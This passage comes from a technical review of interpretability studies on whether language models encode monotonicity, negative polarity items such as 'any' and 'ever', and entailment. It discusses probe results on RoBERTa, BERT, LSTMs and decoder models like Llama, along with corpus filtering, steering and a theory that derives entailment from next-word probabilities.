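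The CLS vector might also contain more information about negative words than about monotonicity. Rozanova and colleagues cite evidence that NLI models use negation markers to predict non-entailment, even when the negation is irrelevant. A model that does this would need to encode the presence of "not" in its CLS vector, so a probe could score well above chance by detecting that word.

The probes also differed. Both studies used linear probes, but those in the 2023 study were support vector machines, which place the boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes. The CLS vector of RoBERTa-large has 1,024 entries, half as many as the two word vectors together. With only a few thousand training examples, a probe on the longer input can more easily fit accidental patterns. This would hurt the probe most where monotonicity is weakly encoded, which matches the larger difference for the MultiNLI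 model.

The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Running each type of probe on each vector, with the same data split, would be. For now, the 59% score is best read as a result about the final-layer vectors of the substituted words. The MultiNLI model may still encode information about monotonicity elsewhere, and the 75% score suggests that it does.

### The BERT model that breaks the pattern

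In the 2021 study, probes detected monotonicity more accurately in the models that did well on NLI-XY, with one clear exception. Probes on BERT-base trained on SNLI scored 73%, compared with 59% for RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, but the BERT model itself got only 49% of the inferences right. BERT may represent monotonicity without using it, but these scores don't establish that.

A more ordinary explanation is that something is wrong with this particular BERT model. Rozanova and colleagues tested a model of the same name on SNLI, its training task, and it scored only 40.8%. The BERT model that Geiger and colleagues trained on SNLI scored 90.8%. A score this low suggests that the saved copy of the model is faulty or that the test program misread its outputs. An NLI model outputs one number per label, and if the program matches those numbers to the wrong labels, it counts correct answers as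 wrong.

The model's CLS vector is also unusual, so misread outputs can't fully explain its results. A probe is trained to predict labels directly from this vector, so the order of the model's own output labels doesn't affect it. Yet probes for the entailment label scored 42.4% on this model, worse than guessing between two labels, compared with at least 73.6% on the three RoBERTa models. The lexical relation was also harder to read from this BERT model than from the RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI. The training on SNLI may have gone wrong, so that the model barely learned the task.

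The high monotonicity score may then come from BERT's pretraining, which teaches it to distinguish "no", "every" and "some", rather than from its training on SNLI.

After the same BERT is trained on HELP, probes predict monotonicity from its CLS vector with 82.7% accuracy. On MoNLI, however, Rozanova and colleagues found that a model with the same training got 85.0% of the downward monotone examples right but only 30.9% of the upward monotone ones. It mostly answered as if every context were downward monotone. The model apparently encoded the information needed to distinguish the two kinds of context, but its answers did not reflect it. The doubts about the original model apply here too, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

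### Why better probe scores do not show use

Rozanova and colleagues conclude from the 2021 study that HELP training both strengthened monotonicity features and improved performance. The RoBERTa models support this, since both scores rise after HELP. The evidence is too limited to establish that the models answer better because they now represent monotonicity.

The 2023 table compares only five models. The same two have the highest monotonicity scores and the highest task scores, and both are versions of one RoBERTa trained on HELP. Among the other three, the order is exactly reversed. The RoBERTa trained only on MultiNLI has the lowest monotonicity score and the highest task score of the three, although the other two are the doubtful BERT models.

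Natural logic also needs the lexical relation, and probe scores for it do not follow the task scores either. In the RoBERTa model that learned to label contexts before training on HELP, the probe score for the lexical relation was only 62.7%, about 18 points lower than in the other two RoBERTa models, yet the model's answers were as good as those of the model trained on HELP alone. This makes sense if earlier layers combine monotonicity and the lexical relation, and the CLS vector needs to keep only the resulting entailment label, which was easier to read from this model than from any other. A model may therefore use a feature in its reasoning even if a probe cannot easily find it in the last layer.

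Probes can also find monotonicity in a model that often gets the entailment label wrong. RoBERTa trained only on MultiNLI labeled 57.4% of the examples correctly, slightly less than if it had treated every context as upward monotone. Yet a linear probe predicted monotonicity from its CLS vector with 75.4% accuracy, and the correct entailment label with 73.6% accuracy, using the same vector as the model's own classifier.

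HELP training could therefore have improved the answers partly by changing how the classifier uses the vector. It raised the model's accuracy by about 22 points, from 57.4% to 79.8%, but raised the entailment-label probe's score by only 4.5 points. Replacing the MultiNLI model's classifier with a probe, without changing the rest of the model, gives an improvement of about 16 points. The probe had the advantage of training on NLI-XY examples, but the result still shows that accuracy can rise a lot without an equally large change in what the vectors contain.

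## Do language models connect monotonicity with words such as "any" and "ever"?

Small recurrent language models appear to connect monotonicity with negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "any" and "ever". Jumelet and colleagues found that these models encode many kinds of downward monotone context in a partly shared way, and that this encoding aligns with the weights the models use to predict NPIs. It is less clear that the encoding represents monotonicity, because every context the researchers labelled downward monotone also allows NPIs. Larger models place English NPIs almost perfectly, but the evidence on how they do it is mixed.

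### A test without entailment labels

An NLI test needs labelled sentence pairs and usually a model trained on such pairs, so a failure may only reflect gaps in the training data. A test with NPIs needs no labelled inferences or further training, because a language model already assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can compare the probability of "ever" after "A lady rarely" with its probability after "A lady sometimes". If the model uses monotonicity to place NPIs, "ever" should be more probable after "rarely".

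The test makes sense only if NPIs depend on monotonicity, and they seem to in people. Chemla (2014), in *Logic in Grammar*, describes an experiment with Vincent Homer and Daniel Rothschild, published in 2011. The 48 participants judged sentences about visiting aliens, a topic on which they had few prior beliefs. They rated how natural the French NPI "le moindre" sounded in various contexts, and also rated inferences in those contexts, such as the step from "has tasted salmon" to "has tasted smoked salmon".

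On average, ratings of downward inferences explained 28% of the variation in the NPI ratings, and ratings of upward inferences explained 23%. Together they explained 45%. An NPI sounds better the more its context seems downward monotone and the less it seems upward monotone.

The acceptability of NPIs such as "any" depends on whether people perceive the context as downward monotone, which can differ from whether it logically is. *Transformers in the loop* (Bylinina and Tikhonov, 2021) reports that participants in the 2011 experiment treated "no" as downward monotone only 72% of the time, and "at most" only 56%. Participants also differed from one another. A participant's own inference ratings predicted their NPI ratings better than the inference ratings of about 59% of the other participants did, where chance would be 50%.

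Denić, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of polarity items on inferential judgments*, found that adding a word such as "any" to a premise can also change which conclusions people accept. The effect was clearest for sentences where the correct conclusion is hard to judge, such as "Exactly 12 aliens saw any birds".

### One probe for nine kinds of context

Jumelet and colleagues trained five LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on about 90 million tokens of English Wikipedia. Each had two layers and 71 million parameters. They tested the models on sentences that Warstadt, Cao and colleagues had generated from templates for *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (2019). The sentences cover nine classes of context, each with a downward version that allows an NPI and a nearly identical upward version that does not.

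A linear probe read the hidden state just before the NPI. When trained and tested on all nine classes together, it was right 97% of the time, against 50% for guessing. To test whether the classes share an encoding, the researchers also trained the probe on eight classes and tested it on the ninth. The table gives its accuracy on the class left out. The last column comes from a later experiment on models trained on text without NPIs.

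| Class left out | Downward / upward version | Normal training text | Text without NPIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| determiner negation | no / some | 97% | 94% |
| only | only / even | 94% | 95% |
| adverbs | rarely / sometimes | 93% | 88% |
| embedded questions | wonder whether / say that | 93% | 89% |
| sentential negation | not / really | 91% | 86% |
| conditionals | if / while | 81% | 89% |
| simple questions | did the boy / the boy did | 80% | 78% |
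| quantifiers | every / some | 78% | 77% |
| superlatives | oldest / old | 66% | 57% |

The average for normal text is 86%. The probe scored 93% on adverbs, though it could not have learned from the other classes that "rarely" differs from "sometimes". This means that the models encode "rarely" in a similar way to "no" and "only". The lower averages on new classes suggest that the 97% score relied partly on cues specific to one class. Superlatives seem to share little of their encoding with the other classes. The score for conditionals is unreliable because it varied widely among the five models.

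### From the probe to the next word

The probe's success does not show whether the models use this information. Jumelet and colleagues therefore checked how often an NPI was more probable in the downward version of a sentence than in the upward one. The share of pairs in which it was ranged from 72% for simple questions to 93% for determiner negation. They compared the probability of the NPI alone because the probability of a whole sentence also depends on unrelated words, such as how likely "boy" is after "the". Earlier studies had found that LSTMs performed below chance, which may be partly because they compared whole sentences.

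The next experiment compared the probe with the model's output layer. That layer has one weight vector **d** for each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, and it scores a word by multiplying **d** with the hidden state. The probe also has a single weight vector, **w**, of the same length. The cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

cos(**w**, **d**) = **w** · **d** / (‖**w**‖ ‖**d**‖)

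Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The calculation below uses an invented vocabulary of six words and vectors with only two entries. The probe's vector is (4, 3), and higher probe outputs mean "downward".

| Word (invented vectors) | **d** | **w** · **d** | Cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ever | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 | 1 |
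| any | (4.8, 1.4) | 23.4 | 0.94 | 2 |
| book | (5, 0) | 20 | 0.80 | 3 |
| yet | (0, 5) | 15 | 0.60 | 4 |
| some | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0.00 | 5 |
| often | (−4, −3) | −25 | −1.00 | 6 |

All the vectors have length 5, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 25. The NPIs "ever", "any" and "yet" rank 1, 2 and 4, so their median rank is 2. If the hidden state moves by (0.4, 0.3), a small step in the probe's direction, the score for "ever" rises by 2.4, the score for "some" stays the same and the score for "often" falls by 2.5. In this model, a step that raises the probe's score for downward monotonicity also makes "ever" more likely compared with "some" or "often".

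In the real models, the median rank of 11 NPIs was 9 out of 50,000. The best possible median is 6, when the NPIs fill the first 11 places, and unrelated vectors would give about 25,000. So the probe was not relying on information that the output layer ignores. But Jumelet and colleagues compared weights without altering hidden states, so they did not measure how much the models' predictions depend on this direction.

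### Training without NPIs

The probe was trained on positions where an NPI was either allowed or not, so the overlap may arise because the probe detects only whether an NPI could come next. To test this, Jumelet and colleagues deleted every sentence containing any of 40 NPI expressions from the training data, then trained five new language models on the rest.

The probe still scored 95% on the nine classes together. Its average on classes left out of its training was 84%, only two points lower than before. These models were trained on text with almost no NPIs, so they must have used other evidence to learn to distinguish the two kinds of context. A few NPIs probably remained in the text, because the filter did not remove expressions that also have ordinary uses, such as "a bit".

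A model might also memorise combinations, such as "rarely" followed by "any". For each class, Jumelet and colleagues deleted the sentences in which an NPI followed an expression of that class, such as "Mary rarely ate any cookies", but kept ones like "Mary rarely ate cookies". They trained three models on each of the nine filtered texts.

In the table, "NPI accuracy" is the share of pairs in which the NPI was more probable in the downward version. The ranks come from probes trained on a single class. "Filtered" means the model's training data contained no NPIs after expressions of that class.

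| Class | NPI accuracy | NPI accuracy, filtered | Median NPI rank | Median NPI rank, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner negation | 93% | 89% | 16 | 622 |
| adverbs | 88% | 81% | 14 | 35 |
| embedded questions | 85% | 83% | 82 | 297 |
| only | 84% | 74% | 449 | 1,418 |
| sentential negation | 82% | 69% | 28 | 1,152 |
| conditionals | 80% | 65% | 1,121 | 6,634 |
| quantifiers | 79% | 69% | 206 | 1,509 |
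| superlatives | 76% | 72% | 1,248 | 3,288 |
| simple questions | 72% | 68% | 14,124 | 28,670 |

Average accuracy fell from 82% to 74% but stayed above chance in every class. The models therefore extended NPIs to contexts where they had never seen one, although memorised combinations also contributed to their normal scores.

The filtered ranks are the best evidence that the classes share a code. The models learned where NPIs can appear by seeing them in the other eight classes, while the probe learned only from the ninth. If the classes had unrelated codes, the ranks would be near 25,000. Jumelet and colleagues describe the change after filtering as slight. That understates the change for sentential negation, where the median rank went from 28 to 1,152, though 1,152 is still in the top 3% of the vocabulary.

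Only simple questions show no connection between monotonicity and words such as "any" and "ever". Jumelet and colleagues point out that no particular word marks a question the way "not" marks negation. The test sentences may also explain the result. "Did the boy" and "The boy did" end in different words, so a probe trained only on such pairs can tell them apart by the last word.

Corpus filtering has since become a method in its own right, and *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) has a chapter on it. Applying it to current models takes a lot of compute, since each test requires training a new model. According to the thesis, the language models of 2018 were less than a thousandth the size of models like ChatGPT.

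### Is the shared property monotonicity?

Jumelet and colleagues leave this open, and some of their results count against it. Questions, "only" and superlatives are not clearly downward monotone. For example, "This is the oldest dish Ann bought" entails "This is the oldest dish Ann bought in Paris" only if we assume that Ann bought it in Paris.

Yet the probe did much better on "only" (94%) and embedded questions (93%) than on "every" (78%), which is uncontroversially downward monotone in its first argument. A probe for valid inferences should have done better on "every". But the sentences with "every" may be harder because the NPI comes inside a relative clause, as in "Every senator who had ever".

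Linguists have proposed other properties that could explain where NPIs appear, including non-veridicality, which Denić and colleagues discuss. An operator is non-veridical if it does not guarantee the truth of the clause it applies to. "If the dancers see the guests" does not imply that they see them, but "While the dancers see the guests" does. The "if" and "while" versions therefore differ in veridicality as well as monotonicity, and a probe could be relying on either.

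An even simpler cue may be enough, namely whether a word that allows NPIs came earlier. In the examples that Jumelet and colleagues give for most classes, the upward version replaces the operator with another word, such as "no" with "some", so a probe could get these right without working out the operator's scope. Recognising words that allow NPIs as a group, even without having seen NPIs near them, would still be an interesting generalisation, but it is less than marking each position as upward or downward monotone.

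Sentences with two reversals could help to separate monotonicity from NPI licensing. "No alien died without seeing doves" entails "No alien died without seeing birds", so the position of "doves" is upward monotone. But that position also allows an NPI, as in "without seeing any birds". A probe trained on simple contexts and tested on this one should label the position "upward" if it tracks the monotonicity of the whole sentence, and "downward" if it tracks whether an NPI can come next. People find such sentences confusing too. Chemla reports that adding "any" made participants more willing to accept the invalid downward inference.

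### BERT, GPT-2 and current models

Warstadt and colleagues tested BERT on the same nine classes using five methods, and the results varied by method. After they fine-tuned BERT to judge acceptability, it almost always scored the acceptable sentence in a pair higher than the unacceptable one, but it was less reliable at classifying both sentences correctly.

They also fine-tuned BERT on eight classes and tested it on the ninth. Its judgments correlated with the correct ones at above 0.9 for conditionals and sentential negation, but at only 0.58 for simple questions. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, so this is weaker evidence about what the model had learned from ordinary text than Jumelet and colleagues' results are.

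BERT was better at identifying words that allow NPIs than at working out their scope. A probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence contained such a word, but so could a classifier that ignored word order and gave each word the same vector in every sentence. Warstadt and colleagues suspect that these words have similar vectors because they all occur near NPIs. The experiment that trained LSTMs on text without NPIs makes this explanation less likely for LSTMs, but it remains possible for BERT. Probes for whether the NPI was in the word's scope gave much less consistent results.

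Bylinina and Tikhonov tested BERT and GPT-2, an early decoder-only model, without fine-tuning. They generated 20,000 sentences containing "any" and varied each one using 12 kinds of subject or negation, as in "Few girls crossed any roads". For BERT, they masked "any" and measured its probability. For GPT-2, they measured how much less predictable the sentence became when it included "any".

Both models reproduced all the contrasts known from experiments with people, including some that logic does not predict. For example, "any" fits better with "no" than with "at most", although both are downward monotone. Bylinina and Tikhonov therefore argue that researchers should compare models with people's judgments, since judging a model that learns from human text against logic may make it look worse than it is.

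They also found that "any" became less likely in both models as the number in a phrase such as "exactly two" increased. A follow-up with 656 people confirmed the effect for "at least" and "more than": participants preferred sentences with "any" when the number was five rather than seventy. Changing the number does not change the monotonicity of these expressions, so monotonicity alone does not explain the results for either people or models.

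Current models rarely make mistakes with English NPIs. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 multilingual open models on pairs such as "Have you sent this to congress yet?" and "You have sent this to congress yet". All of them gave the correct sentence a higher probability in more than 98% of the 212 English pairs. A simple model based on sequences of up to five words did this for only 62% of the pairs, which suggests that nearby words are not enough to identify the correct sentence.

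However, longer-range word associations may be enough to explain these results. Across the 33 languages in the test, every model did worse as the distance between the NPI and the word that allows it grew, though the effect was weaker in larger models. The test also leaves out conditionals and comparatives, and in many of its languages, including Polish and Turkish, the corresponding words mostly need negation itself. A model could get most of these pairs right by detecting negation, so high scores are weak evidence that it connects these words with monotonicity.

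*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a shared mechanism. It uses interchange interventions on decoder-only models, and its main NPI results are for Pythia 1B, a small model. For a pair such as "No student has liked" and "The student has liked", Kumon and Yanaka copied one component's output from one sentence to the other and measured the change in the probability of "any". They repeated this for each component and for eight kinds of context.

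For comparison, Kumon and Yanaka studied sentences in which a word such as "who" stands for a missing object, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". The same few components mattered in every construction of this kind, but the components that mattered for NPIs varied. Information about "no" reached the last token in earlier layers than information from other contexts, and conditionals and superlatives depended most on different components. They conclude that the model lacks the single mechanism for NPIs that a monotonicity account would predict.

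This doesn't necessarily contradict the LSTM results. Kumon and Yanaka looked for the components that carry the information, while Jumelet and colleagues looked at the form it takes just before the NPI. Different components could process "no" and "if" but produce the same representation in the last hidden state. Training a probe on Pythia's hidden states in some contexts and testing it on others would show whether this happens.

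### Why did probes on BERT-type encoders do worse?

Probes on LSTMs recovered the labels easily, while Chen and Gao's probes did poorly at marking every token in BERT-type encoders. Differences between the tasks could explain this even if both kinds of model learn similar things about monotonicity.

An LSTM predicts the next word at every position, so its hidden states need to encode, in a linearly readable form, whether an NPI is allowed. BERT is pretrained mainly to predict words at masked positions, so its final vector for a visible word such as "novel" doesn't need to encode this information, even if the model can predict whether "any" would fit at a masked position.

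Chen and Gao's test was also harder because it used nested operators and unfamiliar sentence structures. In Jumelet and colleagues' short template sentences, a model may only need to detect an earlier operator. A model could produce both results if it groups "no", "rarely" and "only" together but does not compute their combined effects.

Placing NPIs correctly is also a different skill from drawing inferences. For 97% of Bylinina and Tikhonov's natural sentences, BERT gave "any" a higher probability in the negated version. Pretraining had made BERT's word predictions sensitive to negation, but after training on SNLI, the model drew inferences as if "not" were absent.

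## What do probes find about entailment in current large language models?

No published study appears to have probed a large decoder-only model for monotonicity. Researchers have probed such models for which of two words is more general, whether one sentence entails another, whether an argument is valid and whether a statement is true, and linear probes recover most of these properties. In the notation used earlier, they have looked for the lexical relation *r* and the entailment label, which depends on *m* × *r*, but not for the marking *m*. If the test sentences contain few downward monotone contexts, probes could recover both *r* and the label from a model that treats every context as upward monotone.

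### Which of two words is more general?

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) probed the decoder-only models Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. They took word pairs from WordNet, put them into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged each layer's hidden states over all tokens. They then trained a linear probe to classify each pair as synonyms, antonyms, unrelated words, a hypernym pair or a hyponym pair. A hypernym is a more general word and a hyponym is a more specific one. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs.

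At Llama's best layers, the probe was right for 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponym pairs, 75% of hypernym pairs and 74% of synonyms. But a probe could learn that "dog" and "animal" are related without learning which is more general. Diera and Scherp therefore swapped the two words in each test sentence, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. The last column below is the average of the other four.

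| Model | Hypernyms | Hypernyms, swapped | Hyponyms | Hyponyms, swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 69% | 60% | 67% | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 71% | 63% | 74% | 45% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% | 89% | 65% | 81% |

A probe that ignored word order would give a pair the same label in both orders. It could be right in at most one order, so its average accuracy over the two orders could not exceed 50%. Llama's 81% is far above that limit, though the comparison is rough because the scores for the two orders may come from different layers. Llama's hidden states contain the direction from specific to general in a form that a linear probe can detect.

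Swapping the words lowered Llama's score by 7 points on hypernyms and 24 on hyponyms, so the direction of the relation is not equally clear both ways. It is hard to tell which word order caused the larger drop, because the paper's list of examples gives "dog → animal" as hypernymy, but its description of the swapping test gives "The word animal relates to dog".

Diera and Scherp also altered the hidden states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. For each relation, they chose the 256 of Llama's 32,768 features with the largest weights in a probe. When they added the hypernym features to sentences with unrelated words, the share that the probe labelled as hypernyms, choosing among the four relations, rose by 69 percentage points. Removing these features from real hypernym pairs changed the probe's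 label from right to wrong in 35% of cases. For hyponyms, the figures were 75 points and 41%. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect.

These interventions provide little evidence about whether Llama uses the relation. Diera and Scherp measured changes in the probe's output, not in the model's. They picked the features because the probe gave them large weights, so changing them was almost certain to change the probe's answer. Still, the result suggests that under 1% of the features carry much of the information the probe uses.

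The wording around the pair also matters. With the unfamiliar sentence "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over Llama's layers fell from 72% to 47%, although the best layer still did well. An NLI pair changes the wording more, because the two words are in separate sentences and the text includes no question about how they are related.

### Entailment labels in four languages

The most direct study of entailment labels is a bachelor thesis, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026). It compared Olmo 3 7B Instruct, trained almost entirely on English, with Tiny Aya Global, a smaller model trained to be multilingual. The sentence pairs came from SICK, an NLI dataset with 9,840 English pairs and matching versions in Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. In one typical pair, the premise describes a woman wearing "an Egyptian hat on her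 head" and the hypothesis describes her wearing "an Egyptian headdress".

Each model received a prompt for one of the three NLI labels. A linear probe at each layer was trained to predict the correct label from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The table compares the final-layer probes with the models' own answers, using F1 averaged over the three labels. Always answering "neutral" would score 0.24, or 0.26 in Japanese.

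| Language | Olmo's answers | Probe on Olmo | Aya's answers | Probe on Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Dutch | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Japanese | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The probe beat the model in every case, by the widest margin for Olmo in Japanese. Only 125 of Olmo's 4,906 Japanese answers could not be matched to a label, and the scores leave those out, so unreadable answers don't explain the gap. Olmo may compute the relation but fail to connect it with the Japanese words for the labels. The comparison also favours the probe, which trained on 4,439 labelled pairs and could learn how SICK's annotators separate neutral from the other labels, whereas the models had to rely on the prompt. The RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI showed a similar gap.

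To measure selectivity, Ramos Fernandez gave every noun a random label and labelled each pair by its first noun. In the early layers selectivity was negative, at about −0.2 in Olmo, so the probes memorised the nouns' random labels more accurately than they predicted entailment. It became positive around layers 10 to 12 and levelled off in the middle and later layers. In Olmo's final layer it was 0.26 for English, 0.22 for Spanish, 0.16 for Dutch and 0.14 for Japanese. In Aya it stayed near 0.15 for all four languages.

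This control catches a probe that memorises nouns, but not one that relies on how similar the two sentences are. In the English data, the premise and hypothesis share 61% of their combined vocabulary in entailments and 66% in contradictions, but only 36% in neutral pairs. A probe could therefore get many labels right just from low word overlap, which helps to pick out neutral pairs, and negative words, which often mark contradictions. The thesis acknowledges such shortcuts but does not compare the probes with a classifier that uses only them, so it is unclear how much of the 0.90 reflects entailment. The thesis also gives no separate score for downward monotone contexts.

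#### Transfer between languages

A probe trained in one language can be tested in another without retraining. In Olmo, this worked best in the middle layers, especially between Spanish and Dutch. In those layers, probes trained on Japanese did well on the other languages, but probes trained on the others did badly on Japanese. Aya's results were erratic until the probes had two rounds of extra training in the new language. This training sharply improved the probes in both models, although it hardly changed their weights (the cosine between old and new weights was at least 0.998).

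Such a small correction may mean that entailment has nearly the same direction in each language, but the vectors as a whole are shifted. Probes trained separately on English, Spanish and Dutch also had similar weights, with cosines of about 0.7 to 0.8 in the middle layers. Cosines with the Japanese probe were about 0.6. For the random noun labels, cosines in Olmo stayed below 0.2.

Part of this similarity may come from the shared training data. The four datasets are translations of one another, so the probes were trained on the same scenes with mostly the same labels. If a model represents "a man playing a guitar" similarly in every language, the probes will be similar even if they rely on the content of the sentences rather than on entailment. Training them on different sentences in each language would separate the two explanations.

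### Valid arguments and plausible conclusions

An argument is valid if its premises together entail its conclusion, so a probe for validity tests for entailment with more than one premise. Ramos Fernandez cites two earlier studies of this kind. Pirozelli and colleagues (2023) could decode validity mostly from the higher layers of encoders, and Manigrasso and colleagues (2024) located logical deductions in the middle to late layers. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and found information about validity concentrated in the third quarter of the layers.

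They found information about plausibility in the same place, which is a problem because models confuse the two. Take "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore some dogs are cats." The argument is valid, given that canines exist, but the conclusion is false. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms that cross validity with plausibility. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B:

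| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | plausible | 100% | 98.7% |
| valid | implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| invalid | plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| invalid | implausible | 98.0% | 100% |

When the model answered directly, it was nearly perfect if the right answer was also the one plausibility suggested, and much worse if it wasn't. A validity probe trained on ordinary arguments, most of which are either both valid and plausible or neither, could also rely on plausibility instead of validity.

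To find out how the model encodes validity and plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity vector by subtracting the average hidden state before the answer "invalid" from the average before "valid". They computed a plausibility vector in the same way, from the model's judgments of single statements as true or false. Adding or subtracting the validity vector in the late layers reversed almost every validity judgment, while doing so in the early layers had almost no effect.

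The validity and plausibility vectors were similar, with an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models. This similarity probably doesn't come from a shared code for "positive answer", because the validity vector had a cosine of only 0.10 to 0.13 with a vector for whether one word is more general than another. Adding the plausibility vector changed judgments of validity, and adding the validity vector changed judgments of plausibility. Across models, the more similar the two vectors were, the more plausibility distorted the answers.

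This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses the information, but it is limited. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the hidden states by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, so their vector represents the judgment the model is about to give, right or wrong. It does not show how the model reached that judgment, and close to the output it may encode little more than which word comes next.

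Valentino and colleagues tried to remove the bias by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Their vector was the average difference between states that led to correct answers and states that led to biased ones, multiplied by a number α that sets its strength and direction. With the best α, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 85.1% and its bias score fell from 30.8 to 14.0. Steering did not help two of the eight models when they were given no worked examples, and for two others the best α was negative, which pushes the model away from the states that led to correct answers.

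The sign of α determined whether accuracy improved on valid or on invalid arguments. The vector thus seems to make one label more likely whatever the argument, which helps a model that gives the other label too often. A vector that tracked logical validity would push valid arguments towards "valid" and invalid ones towards "invalid". Valentino and colleagues' improved method comes closer to this by choosing the sign separately for each argument. It finds the training arguments with the most similar hidden states and checks whether most of them were valid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points, but part of the gain may come from the lookup, which is itself a classifier trained on labelled arguments.

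### Why a truth probe is not an entailment probe

Whether a single statement is true depends on how the world is, while one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment? |
|---|---|---|
| All dogs are mammals. (true) | All poodles are mammals. (true) | yes |
| All dogs are mammals. (true) | All cats are mammals. (true) | no |
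| All dogs are reptiles. (false) | All poodles are reptiles. (false) | yes |
| All mammals are dogs. (false) | All poodles are dogs. (true) | yes |

If the premise is true and the hypothesis is false, the premise does not entail the hypothesis. In every other case, knowing whether each statement is true does not settle whether there is entailment. Three of the four inferences above replace the first argument of "all" with a more specific term, which is valid because that position is downward monotone, whether or not the sentences are true. A probe could label all eight statements correctly as true or false without any information about monotonicity.

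Truth seems to be linearly readable in large models. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports evidence for this from probes, visualisations and interventions. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that a linear classifier could separate true from false statements by the early to middle layers, and that the separation faded in later layers. But the LLaMA probes described earlier failed on negated statements, so a direction that separates true from false statements in one dataset may not represent truth in general.

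Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of how such a direction could arise. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements in the training text, and false ones alongside false ones, telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text of this kind, and it first memorised individual facts, then gradually learned to separate true from false linearly. Something similar might happen with entailment if people write two sentences together more or less often when one entails the other.

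### Could next-word prediction teach entailment?

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that it could, under strong assumptions about speakers. Their simplest speaker picks at random from all the sentences they believe to be true. For text written by such speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) = p(x, x)

where p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. If x entails y, then y is true whenever x is, so the speaker is as likely to continue with y as to repeat x.

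This covers downward inferences too, as an invented example shows. Suppose Ann is equally likely to have bought a novel, only a cookery book, or nothing. The speaker knows which, and chooses among four sentences: "Ann bought a novel", "Ann bought a book", "Ann did not buy a novel", and "Ann did not buy a book". Exactly two are true in each situation.

| x | y | p(x, y) | p(x, x) | Does x entail y? |
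|---|---|---|---|---|
| bought a novel | bought a book | 1/12 | 1/12 | yes |
| bought a book | bought a novel | 1/12 | 2/12 | no |
| did not buy a book | did not buy a novel | 1/12 | 1/12 | yes |
| did not buy a novel | did not buy a book | 1/12 | 2/12 | no |

The probabilities reflect the reversal under negation without any labels.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also studied speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. Such a speaker, with beliefs w, continues x with y with a probability proportional to

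exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y))

Here I is the information that y adds after x, c is the cost of saying y, and α is the weight the speaker gives to information. The test then becomes

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops. Each side compares saying y with saying nothing more. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, just as it adds none after y itself. Only the cost of y is left, and that is the same on both sides. The authors later corrected the theorem, because pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

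The proof concerns an ideal model that knows the exact probability of every text. Estimating those probabilities by counting would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of p(y, y) accurate, because people rarely say the same thing twice in a row.

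#### The test works backwards

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, with four large NLI datasets. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a score:

E(x, y) = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end)

The theory predicts a score near 0 for entailment and a higher one otherwise, because an informative speaker would avoid adding "I have a cat" to "I have two cats". The scores distinguished the two groups better than chance and better than a length baseline, but in the opposite direction, with entailed sentences scoring higher. The pattern was clearer in models better at predicting text, and it remained when the researchers left out contradictions.

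This is probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In a sample of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them. Under the researchers' assumptions, a speaker who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 22,000. Around 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, often for emphasis, and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

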